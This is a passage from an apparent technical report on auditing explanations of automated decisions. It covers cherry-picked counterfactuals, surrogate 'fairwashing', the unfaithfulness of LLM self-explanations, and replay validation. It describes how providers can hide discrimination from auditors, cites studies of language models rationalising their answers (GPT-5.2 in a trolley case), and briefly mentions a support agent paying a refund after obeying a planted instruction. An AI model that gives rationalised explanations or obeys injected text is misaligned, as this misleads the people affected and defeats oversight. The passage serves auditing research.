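Judging that a provider reported the wrong counterfactual requires a standard for the right one. Hinns and colleagues take their standard from the "explanation specification", their term for the complete procedure that produces an explanation, including the models, the data, the search methods and the rule for ranking the results.

Let $F$ be the set of models under consideration and $M$ the set of search methods. Write $m(f,x)$ for the counterfactual that method $m$ returns for model $f$ and applicant $x$. Each random seed counts as a separate method, so every method returns exactly one result. The admissible explanations for the applicant are then

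$$E(x) = \{\, m(f,x) : m \in M \text{ and } f \in F \,\}$$

A utility function $u(x,e)$ scores each candidate $e$, for example by counting how few features it changes. The candidates are in order of score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and a reported explanation counts as cherry-picked if

$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

By this definition, reporting the second-best candidate is cherry-picking just as much as reporting the worst.

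Hinns and colleagues illustrate the definition with a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model refuses her loan application, and the search finds five altered versions of her profile that the model would approve.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
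| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Suppose the lender's rule is to report the candidate that changes the fewest features. That candidate is e1, so the letter has to mention gender. If the lender avoids this by reporting e3 instead, it is cherry-picking under its own rule, because e3 changes more features, giving the applicant €1,000 more income, a permanent contract and one more year of age.

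But the lender can announce a different rule after looking at the candidates. It might say that it reports the closest one, measured by straight-line distance. To make the features comparable, it scales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and her candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A change of gender or contract counts as 1. The distances for e1 and e3 are

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.044 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.025$$

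Now e3 comes first, and the letter seems to follow from a respectable rule. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, where the provider leaves something it used or tried out of the disclosed specification. Here, the provider left out the original ranking rule.

The margin between e1 and e3 is small, and it depends on the other candidates because they set the scale. If the search had also found a woman with an income of €40,000, a permanent contract and an age of 35, the range of incomes would grow from €10,000 to €15,000, and e1 would return to first place, at 1.020 against 1.022 for e3. The new candidate would rank fifth out of six. A lender could therefore change which candidate ranks first by choosing which lower-ranked candidates to include, even if it kept the same distance formula.

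### What an auditor can find with the full procedure

An auditor sees only the specification that the provider states, which may not be the one the provider used to choose the counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues consider what the auditor can detect when given the full stated procedure, part of it, or only the explanations.

They tested full access on the Adult Income data, using a random forest and running random DiCE with ten seeds to give each person ten candidate counterfactuals. The imaginary provider secretly avoided any candidate that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When it claimed to report the closest candidate, an auditor who repeated the procedure for ten people found closer ones that it had passed over. The auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases when the provider instead claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes. Many candidates tied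 on that measure, so the provider could pick one that did not change the sensitive features. Across 100 cases, however, the auditor could detect the manipulation from eight explanations that changed more features than necessary.

A small sample can miss the selection. If about 8% of cases reveal it, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 43% of the time, since $0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The share of revealing cases will vary with the model and the data, and a stated rule that produces more ties will lower it.

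An auditor cannot find out what the provider left out of the specification by sampling more letters. If a lender ran fifty seeds and disclosed only the ten that suited it, the auditor could still reproduce every letter. Reproducing a letter shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not that the provider tried nothing else.

### When the seeds are missing

Without the seeds, an auditor cannot rebuild the list of candidates and has to judge the explanations by their quality. But a search that avoids certain features does not always need more changes, even though it has fewer options. Hinns and colleagues tested this with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. For each seed, they ran DiCE once with every feature available and once barred from changing the sensitive features, and averaged the number of features changed over the same 500 people. The restricted search had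 the lower average in 25 of the 100 pairs.

An exhaustive search could never give this result, because every option available to the restricted search is also available to the unrestricted one. DiCE can give it because it stops at its first success. Ruling out some features can steer it away from changes that achieve little, so it may find a shorter explanation. A provider that hides its model's use of sex may therefore produce explanations that score better on the standard measures.

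The restriction did not improve sparsity in the other 75 pairs, so an auditor who could run both versions many times might well detect a difference on average. But an auditor with one set of letters from an unknown seed cannot tell a restricted search from an unrestricted one that did poorly by chance. Variation between versions of DiCE was even larger. The experiment covers only one family of methods, one kind of model and one dataset, and the exact proportions may not hold for others. Searches that stop early are common, though, and Hinns and colleagues trust setting the procedure in advance more than detection afterwards.

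### When the auditor has only the explanations

Rejected applicants who pool their letters, or journalists who collect them, may know nothing about the model or the search. Hinns and colleagues prove that, without this knowledge, such outsiders cannot detect cherry-picking if the models, methods and ranking rule are unrestricted. For any counterfactual, some possible model and method would return it, so every counterfactual is admissible and nobody can show that the reported one was not the best.

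This proof depends heavily on its premises. Suppose the auditor knew that the rule was to change as few features as possible. If every imaginable counterfactual is admissible, one of them always changes just one feature, so any letter that mentions two features is cherry-picked. The auditor would condemn almost every provider, which is no more useful than clearing them all. Cherry-picking in this sense has no practical meaning until someone specifies the models, the methods and the ranking rule.

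The audit may be easy once the seeds are disclosed. With ten seeds, the auditor only has to rank ten candidates. Even in a huge set, finding one better candidate is enough to expose the provider, but clearing the provider requires checking every candidate.

For some models, an auditor can skip the list and calculate the best counterfactual directly. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys how hard this is for different models. For a linear formula or a single decision tree, a program can find the closest counterfactual in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Artelt and colleagues also prove that, if P and NP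 differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a rough approximation for these models when the features are yes-or-no.

Those are worst-case results, and ordinary searches often find useful counterfactuals. But an auditor of a large neural network can seldom be sure that no better counterfactual exists. A bank that uses a linear scorecard and publishes its ranking rule would find it much harder to hide one.

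Another advantage of simple models is that they cannot produce some combinations of explanations. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves one gender only above an income of €50,000 and the other only at or below it. One refused applicant would be told that she should have earned more, and another that he should have earned less. No linear model could produce both explanations, because an extra euro changes every applicant's score by the same amount. The two explanations would therefore be enough to disprove a provider's claim that they came from a linear model.

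The general version of this result uses the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern of decisions a family of models can produce. If the letters imply a pattern too complicated for the stated family, the provider has misdescribed its procedure. This exception is narrow because it only detects false claims about the kind of model. The lender that adds ten points for men does use a linear formula, and it could leave sex out of every letter without contradicting that.

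### Comparing decisions and explanations from outside

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a person who receives one decision and one explanation to somebody turned away by a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who rejects people for the colour of their skin will give some other reason, such as their shoes. The person can confirm that he is wearing those shoes and was refused entry, but not whether the bouncer turns away everybody who wears them.

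Le Merrer and Trédan prove that an online service can always explain a discriminatory decision without revealing the discrimination. After making the decision, the service can invent a second model that ignores the forbidden features but reaches the same decision in this case, and explain that model instead. Such a model always exists because it has to match only one decision. It could even be a rule that rejects this one person and accepts everyone else.

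Organisations that investigate clubs for racial discrimination send several people who differ only in skin colour. Similarly, a user of an online service can send many queries and look for explanations that contradict the service's other decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan simulated this with a neural network and German credit data, and found that the user was unlikely to spot a contradiction in practical settings.

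Comparing applicants' letters for contradictions is even less useful against a provider who selects true counterfactuals, because statements that are all true of the same model cannot contradict one another. Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the recorded sex still works, because that test compares the decisions rather than the letters.

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2022) examined what recipients could discover if they were isolated and if they shared everything. It used the Florida reoffending data, which include scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The justifications were statistical comparisons rather than counterfactuals, but the provider had the same freedom to choose among them. In each, the provider stated that past defendants who shared one or two characteristics with the defendant, such as the charge and the number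 of earlier convictions, had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants overall. The provider could try every combination and report one that supported its decision, but could not mention age, sex or race.

For 846 of the 1,235 people in the test, the provider could justify either a high-risk or a low-risk label. It could defend 91% of the actual COMPAS decisions, 88% of the decisions of a system that sorted people by race, and 83% of decisions made at random. A recipient could confirm all of these statistics in public records and still learn almost nothing about the system.

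Zhou and Joachims then assumed that everybody published their decisions and justifications. They calculated how often the other people a justification applied to had received the same decision. The average was 67% for the original system, 61% for the race-based one and 49% for the random one. A low figure could mean that the provider was dishonest, or that no justification with two features can describe a complicated system well. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating these possibilities.

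Comparing different sets of justifications worked better. With up to three features per justification, allowing justifications to mention race raised the figure from 62% to 92% for the race-based system, but only from 67% to 69% for the original system. A system that gave race less weight would presumably show a smaller jump. An auditor can generate the justifications from the decisions and case records, so the comparison requires no explanations from the provider. This supports Bordt and colleagues' argument that examiners of a whole system should test its decisions directly.

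### Detecting misleading surrogates

Auditors have a somewhat better chance of detecting rationalisation when the provider explains its decisions with a surrogate model. Overall agreement between the surrogate and the real model is a poor guide to rationalisation, and Aïvodji and colleagues expected detection to be difficult in practice. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, instead examine how well the surrogate matches the model within each subgroup. In the earlier example of a hundred applicants, the surrogate agreed with the lender on all 50 women but only 40 of the 50 men, so all of its disagreements with the model were among the men.

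A careful company could give its surrogate the same number of errors for men and women and still hide the gap in the lender's approvals. Suppose the surrogate rejected five men whom the lender had approved and approved five women whom the lender had rejected. It would agree with the lender on 45 of 50 decisions in each group, but it would approve 20 people from each, so the gap would disappear. An auditor therefore has to compare the kinds of error as well as their number.

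Shamsabadi and colleagues report that their detector, FRAUD-Detect, is robust to an adversary who knows about it and tries to evade it. However, an imperfect surrogate inevitably produces some differences between subgroups, so a difference is grounds for suspicion rather than proof. The detector also cannot catch selective use of true counterfactuals, because these describe the real model correctly and there is no disagreement to find.

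### Protecting the auditor's own search

An auditor with access to the model can run a separate search instead of relying on the provider's choices, but even this is not completely safe. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a developer can train an unfair model to look fair under standard counterfactual searches. They tested three defences on neural networks that predict violent crime in American communities. Without any defence, the worst of these models had a hidden bias that let the favoured group get a better outcome with a change one-twentieth the size of the one the other group needed.

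Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the case reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2. The manipulated model was also less accurate under this defence, at 75% compared with about 81%. Starting from a random point left the advantage at a factor of 4.3 but lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Smaller models left less room to hide anything. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter substantially reduced the advantage, but it also lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. A developer who cares about accuracy will be reluctant to accept that loss, although Slack and colleagues recommend using the most compact model that meets the application's needs.

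Reducing the number of features that the search could change, from 99 to as few as 59, also weakened the manipulation and had little effect on accuracy. This looks like the easiest defence, but a provider could use it to make explanations more selective. Slack and colleagues removed features at random, whereas a provider who chose the features could keep sex and race out of the explanations and call it a security measure. The auditor should therefore choose which features to drop, and let the search keep changing the sensitive ones.

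## When a language model explains its own decision

A search program tests candidate counterfactuals on the model, so the one it returns normally does change the model's decision, though the provider may still use it selectively. A language model that explains its own decision runs no such test. It generates the explanation as it does any other text, by continuing from the case and the answer it has already given. A statement such as "with €9,000 more income I would have approved this loan" is therefore a guess about the model's own behaviour, and it reaches the applicant unchecked.

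A language model's explanation of a decision can differ from how it actually made the decision. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to this problem. That work showed that a model's reasoning text can interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively, to reach a conclusion that seems settled in advance. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

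Many tests from that period plant a cue in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the reasoning text mentions the cue's influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests are becoming less useful because the cues influence newer models less often. But in Hase and Potts's experiments, one set of six cues still changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 35% of exam questions, and a second set changed 16%.

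### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A self-generated counterfactual is a change to the input that a language model proposes when asked what would have altered its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, imagine a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. When a clinician asks what would have changed the prediction, the model answers that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. The clinician can test this by entering the altered record in a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier answer.

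The claim can fail in two ways. The model may still predict high risk at 110, which makes the counterfactual invalid. Or it may predict low risk at both 110 and 134, in which case the claim is true but almost useless, because it leads the clinician to think the patient needs a drop of 25 points when one point would be enough.

To measure the second failure, a researcher has to know the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, and nobody can try every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues avoided this problem by using three small datasets, on incomes, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of two to four features. The income data paired 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. Seven models classified every case, which mapped each model's whole decision boundary. Each model then proposed a counterfactual for every case.

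The size of a change was its Gower's distance, which averages the changes over all the features, each as a share of that feature's range. Write $z$ for the original case, $z'$ for the model's suggestion and $z^*$ for the nearest case that would have flipped the answer. The excess distance is

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

Suppose a model values a house at less than $1.5 million. The house has 5,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and 2,000 more square feet would change the model's answer. Measured against this dataset's ranges, that change has a distance of 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.59 and the excess is 0.54. OpenAI's o3 did propose that largest house 46% of the time when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5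 million.

When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked. Average validity on the income data was 97.14%, and o3 reached 100% on all three datasets. But o3's average excess distance was 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, and across all the models only 2.89% of suggestions matched the smallest change. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, average validity on the income data fell to 36.30%, because the models mostly suggested changes too small to cross the boundary. Exact matches rose to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

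An auditor who reruns the altered case will catch an invalid counterfactual immediately. One that overshoots passes the rerun, but the auditor learns hardly anything about this particular model from it, because any model that predicts higher prices for bigger houses would also predict a higher price for the largest one. It is true of systems that work quite differently, as is the lender's claim about €9,000.

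Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for these results: that the decision boundary was unstable, and that the models couldn't compare distances. When they reworded the income question 50 times, 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 70B stayed invalid every time. Some models did struggle to compare distances, but o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no attempt to predict its own answers. Instead, it wrote about the classifier as if it were another system. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised the validity of its counterfactuals only from 21.44% to 23.34%. The researchers suspect the cause lies in training, which rewards knowledge of the outside world but not accurate predictions of what the model would do in a separate conversation.

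A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about validity. It tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models edited film reviews to reverse their own judgement of the reviewer's opinion, and short passages to reverse their judgement of whether a statement followed from the passage. The largest models succeeded in 87% to 94% of cases and the smallest in 4% to 51%, depending on the family and task. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

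The edits also stayed close to the original text, but this doesn't show that they stayed close to the decision boundary, which nobody can map for free text. Film reviews are also an easy case, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change the output of almost any competent classifier. A model can therefore succeed by using general patterns of English, without any information about its own decision process.

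One prompt in this study gives reason to be wary of judging explanations by how they look. It told the model to list the words that had caused its answer and then change only those. In 15 of 20 settings, this prompt produced the edits closest to the original text, and in 15 it produced the edits that best matched the words human annotators had marked as relevant. But it did not reliably produce more edits that worked. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate was 94% with the plain prompt and 83% with this one.

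### Predicting the model from its explanation

The models in both of those studies are well behind the ones now in use. The evidence on somewhat newer models comes from a different test, counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed questions. The observer may be a person or another language model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) splits this into precision (whether the observer's predictions are right) and generality (whether the explanation supports predictions about inputs beyond the original one). The model has less room to pick a convenient example than with a self-generated counterfactual, because somebody else chooses the changed questions.

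An observer can often guess the answer without any explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues measure how much of the remaining gap the explanation closes. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, their measure is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An observer who is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it has gained 9 of the 30 available percentage points, or 0.3.

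They applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used five language models as observers. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered subjects from heart disease to staff turnover, and most pairs came from existing records that differed in one or two features. Each model's explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, which is good evidence that self-explanations carry information about behaviour.

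Most of that information doesn't depend on self-knowledge, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements closed 28% to 33% of the gap, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, so they were about nine-tenths as useful. The difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, favoured the models' own explanations in all five families. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

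Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. This looks like rationalisation, because the model dropped the principle when following it would have killed the women. The models answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

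On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues infer that the models mostly struggle to describe how they weigh the main factors and are not hiding a social bias. However, the experiment gave the models no clear incentive to hide anything, so a lender's model that has learned to avoid complaints might behave differently.

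Explanations can also raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without its explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance on 700 questions, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. GPT-4 is an old model and the group was small, but the result suggests that a provider could use explanations to reassure people without informing them.

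### Computed attributions and written rationales

A provider can also give people a feature attribution, which a program computes by altering parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared attributions with models' own written explanations. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their answers to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

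| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's own explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

An explanation the model writes after its answer is probably closest to what a refused applicant would receive, and it helped much less than quoting the most influential sentence. The fourth row matters to any company that computes an explanation properly and then has a language model make it more readable. Rewording made the explanation more fluent but removed most of its benefit.

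Step-by-step reasoning did best, though partly for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini used it to predict Llama, and an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that applied to all three models, such as the fact that the passage never mentioned the office in the question. The test also changes only the question, not the passage, so it cannot show which facts in the passage the first answer depended on.

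### Training models to predict themselves

If ordinary training does not reward models for learning about themselves, developers could add training that does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. When the system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model was wrong in only one of 30. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise warns against judging a model's explanation by a single run.

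Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt not covered in training. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models had learned facts about behaviour that any model could learn, and they showed no sign of privileged access.

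This finding fits poorly with the small advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found for self-explanations. The two studies differ a good deal, since one compared yes-or-no predictions by two small trained models and the other written explanations from 15 models, many of them much stronger. The question is still open, but whichever result holds, self-knowledge accounts for little of what an explanation offers.

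Training has been less successful with explanations in the model's own words. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, which helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. Hase and Potts rewarded a model for reasoning text that let another model predict its answers to changed questions. An observer's score for detecting the influence of planted cues rose by 35 points, but its accuracy on more general changes rose by only 2. A developer could truthfully advertise the 35-point gain without mentioning the 2-point one.

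It is simpler for an auditor to make the edit and see what happens than to ask the model to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can do this, and a complete investigation of one behaviour cost them about one or two dollars. The model's explanation is then useful mainly for suggesting which edits to try.

### Checking explanations of money-laundering alerts

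In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built checks of this kind into the system that writes the explanations. Banks use software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering, and investigators dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert. In this system, a language model receives the bank's policies, the customer's details, the transactions and similar past cases, then recommends an action and cites evidence for its reasons.

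A checking module then takes those reasons, such as a series of deposits each just below a reporting limit, and proposes small changes to the alert that should reverse the recommendation. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a simple scoring model, tests each change. The language model also runs again on the altered alert, and the module checks whether the model's reasons and citations fit the new facts.

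The study's flip rate is the share of alerts for which the system found a small change that altered the validator's outcome or moved its risk score by more than a threshold. The rate was 0.28 for a language model without retrieved evidence, 0.41 with the evidence, and 0.58 once Torres and colleagues added the counterfactual checks.

The flip rate is the share of counterfactuals that flip the validator, which serves as a surrogate model. A change that flips the validator may leave the language model's own recommendation the same. Part of the gain in flip rate also results from the method, because the checks keep only changes that flip the validator.

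For the other 42% of alerts, the system found no such change. Some of these decisions may be sound, since an alert with five separate warning signs can lead to the same decision when any one of them is removed. In others, the reason the language model gave may not have affected the outcome. The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases, and an investigator would need to know which one applies to a given alert.

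The second measure, faithfulness under evidence removal, tests the language model more directly. Torres and colleagues removed a critical piece of evidence the model had cited and reran the model. They checked whether it stopped citing that evidence and whether its reasons or recommendation shifted in the expected direction. The score rose from 0.57 to 0.76 with the counterfactual checks.

That leaves 24% in which the model failed to respond as it should have. It may have kept citing a document it no longer had, or kept its reasoning after losing the evidence that supposedly supported it. In the second case, the cited evidence may not have influenced the recommendation, although other evidence in the file could have justified the same one. The alerts and transactions were synthetic, so the failure rate in a real bank could be higher or lower. A reviewer who only confirmed that the cited documents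 existed would miss nearly all of these failures, because 98% of the system's citations pointed to documents in the file.

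## Replay validation, step by step

The money-laundering system that Torres and colleagues built tests its explanations while the alert, the evidence and the model are still in place. An auditor usually arrives months later, when the bank may have retrained the model and updated its records. The auditor therefore has to recreate the decision before testing any claim about it. Replay validation does both by re-running the recorded decision unchanged, re-running it with the stated change, and comparing the outcomes.

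### The procedure

The auditor first restores the decision context, meaning the model version, inputs, rules in force and any outside information the system used, as they stood at the time. Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DNative-Twin*, call the list of these conditions a replay contract. Their main example is an AI agent that handles a company's purchase requests. The contract specifies the request, a cut-off time and the versions of the policies, tools and model, and marks anything missing or substituted as a possible cause of differences in the replay. The restored copy runs in isolation and has no authority to act, so a replay cannot place a second order.

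The next step is the factual replay, which re-runs the decision with nothing changed. On a pinned system, one the auditor can re-execute exactly, the result should match the record exactly. If it doesn't, the auditor stops, because either the system now running is not the one that made the decision or the record is wrong. In both cases, a counterfactual test would examine something other than the original decision. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which describes a system for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, abandons the test at this point and reports the mismatch as a finding.

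If the factual replay matches, the auditor makes only the stated change and runs the interventional replay. Holding everything else fixed is simple for a scoring formula. For an agent, the auditor fixes the other inputs and the steps before the change but lets the later steps respond. Shah describes a customer-support agent that paid a refund after reading a planted instruction. If an auditor deleted the instruction but forced the agent to repeat its recorded later steps, the agent would pay the refund again, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the instruction had made no difference.

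The auditor then reports a pass if the outcome changed as claimed and a fail if it didn't. If the auditor could not restore the context, or the factual replay did not match, the verdict is "cannot be replayed", and the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* grades the replay of each decision as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists the missing evidence.

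Pang and colleagues have a similar verdict, "unresolved", and one of their tests shows why it is needed. They gave a checker 40 cases in which a tool had timed out but the records did not show the tool's state. The checker compared only the recorded structure of the runs and classed all 40 timeouts as harmless. A provider may well prefer "cannot be replayed" to a fail, and it often controls which records survive. The auditor should therefore publish every such verdict with a list of what was missing.

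### Replaying the refused application

In the scoring example, the woman who was refused has a recorded score of 41 against a pass mark of 50. The factual replay reproduces the score and the refusal, so the auditor can go on to check the claims.

The claim about two more years of work fails with a score of 45. The claims about €9,000 more income and about being male pass with scores of 50 and 51. The income replay doesn't change the sex entry, so its result doesn't show whether sex affected the decision.

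The lender's claim that her sex played no part needs its own replay. Changing the sex entry gets her the loan, so the claim is false. Because each claim needs a separate test, it helps to list every claim in the lender's letter, including implied ones, before running any replays.

Some claims need more than one replay. If the letter gives €9,000 as the smallest raise that would have worked, the auditor also has to try €8,999, which leaves her just short of 50. Because the score rises steadily with income, any smaller raise would fail too. If a learned model could reject a raise of €8,999 but approve a smaller one, the auditor would have to search through the smaller raises as well.

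Comparing scores as well as decisions helps an auditor detect invented causes. Suppose the letter says that the applicant's postcode counted against her. Changing the postcode does not alter the decision, but neither does adding two years of work, which does count in her favour. The extra years raise her score to 45, however, while changing the postcode leaves it the same. Without the scores, the auditor could show only that the postcode did not decide the outcome by itself.

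The factual replay can also match the record when the auditor is running the wrong version. Suppose the lender has since lowered its pass mark to 45, and the auditor runs the new version by mistake. The replay still gives 41 and a refusal, as recorded, but two more years of work now lead to an approval, so the false claim passes. The auditor would have caught the error by replaying other applications too, because anyone the lender had refused with a score from 45 to 49 would now get a loan. A batch of matching decisions near the pass mark is therefore much stronger evidence that the version is right than a single match.

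### Re-running a model and replaying its log

"Replay" refers to several operations that prove different things. The strongest is running the inputs through the model again. Du and Chen call the result on a pinned system "a verified fact, not an estimate". They fix the model's weights, the random seeds and the tool versions. They also run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because a server handling several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can change the output. Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. Pang and colleagues re-ran 50 cases 30 times each under a fixed contract and got the same path every time.

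Another kind of replay needs less computing because it takes the model's responses from a log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that records every event in an agent's run. It stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full request. When a replay reaches a request with the same hash, the software uses the logged response instead of calling the model again. In a demonstration where an agent researches three companies for an investor, a run includes 103 model calls, and two runs from recorded responses produce identical logs.

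ActiveGraph also has a strict mode, which compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. This catches faults such as code that reads the current time instead of the recorded time. A clean result proves that the surrounding software turns the recorded responses into the recorded outcome, but not that the model would give the same responses again. Nakajima says the guarantee covers the log, not the running agent. If someone had altered a response in the log and everything that followed from it, the replay would still reproduce the altered version.

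Recorded responses can still save work in a counterfactual test. ActiveGraph can branch a run at any event by copying the log up to that point and running live from there. If a setting is changed at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the calls from step 150 onwards need to be made again. Reusing the earlier responses is sound because the change cannot affect them.

A recorded response is safe to reuse after the change only if the model would have received the same request. Suppose a language model summarised each applicant's reference before the lender's formula scored her. If the request to the model didn't include her income, the auditor can change the income and keep the recorded summary. If it did, the hash no longer matches and the software makes a fresh call. That call goes to whichever model the provider now serves under the same name, so the branch may combine last year's responses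 with responses from this year's model.

An auditor faces the same choice with the agent's tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) contrasts a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, with a controlled replay that freezes their responses. A live rerun may differ from the original because the agent behaved differently or because the data changed. Freezing the responses removes the second possibility, but the agent may then make a call it didn't make the first time, and the auditor needs a rule for answering it. Pang and colleagues add a third option, a stand-in that returns whatever result the auditor specifies. It can simulate a failed budget check, for example, without using the company's real budget system.

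### Replaying an action against the rules

An auditor can also leave out the model and apply only the policy rules to the agent's actions. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replay for office tasks in which the same action may be safe or unsafe depending on earlier steps. In one task, an agent submits a form to a marketing partner. This is acceptable if the form contains only aggregate statistics, but it breaches policy if the form combines customers' identities with their purchase histories.

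The benchmark has 100 such pairs, each with a violation and a harmless case that ends in the same action. A checker given only the final action detected 9 of the 100 violations, while one that also reconstructed the state of the work detected 96.

Cong and colleagues then examined four weeks of records from an online retailer's marketing assistant. They replayed each flagged action in a sandbox, an isolated copy from which nothing could reach the outside world. They applied fixed rules to the sandbox's event log to determine whether the action would have broken a policy, and counted a flag only if it would have. Their measure of unresolved violations was 0.61, compared with 0.08 for a conventional measure based on outcomes. One reason for the gap is that a campaign draft can contain internal pricing before anyone outside the company receives it.

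This kind of replay proves that a given action in a given state breaks a given rule. Anyone with the rules and the reconstructed state can repeat it without access to the agent's model. But the replay doesn't rerun the agent's decision, so the auditor doesn't learn what the agent would have done if the draft had contained no internal prices. The verdict also depends on the state that a language model reconstructed from the records. If the language model misread them, the rules would return a definite answer about a situation that never arose. On the benchmark, the language model's judgements of risk agreed closely with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

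For the lender's formula, applying the rules is the same as re-running the system, because the rules are the whole system. An agent's rules only limit what it may do, so a refusal that complies with every rule may still have a cause outside them.

### The same decision by a different path

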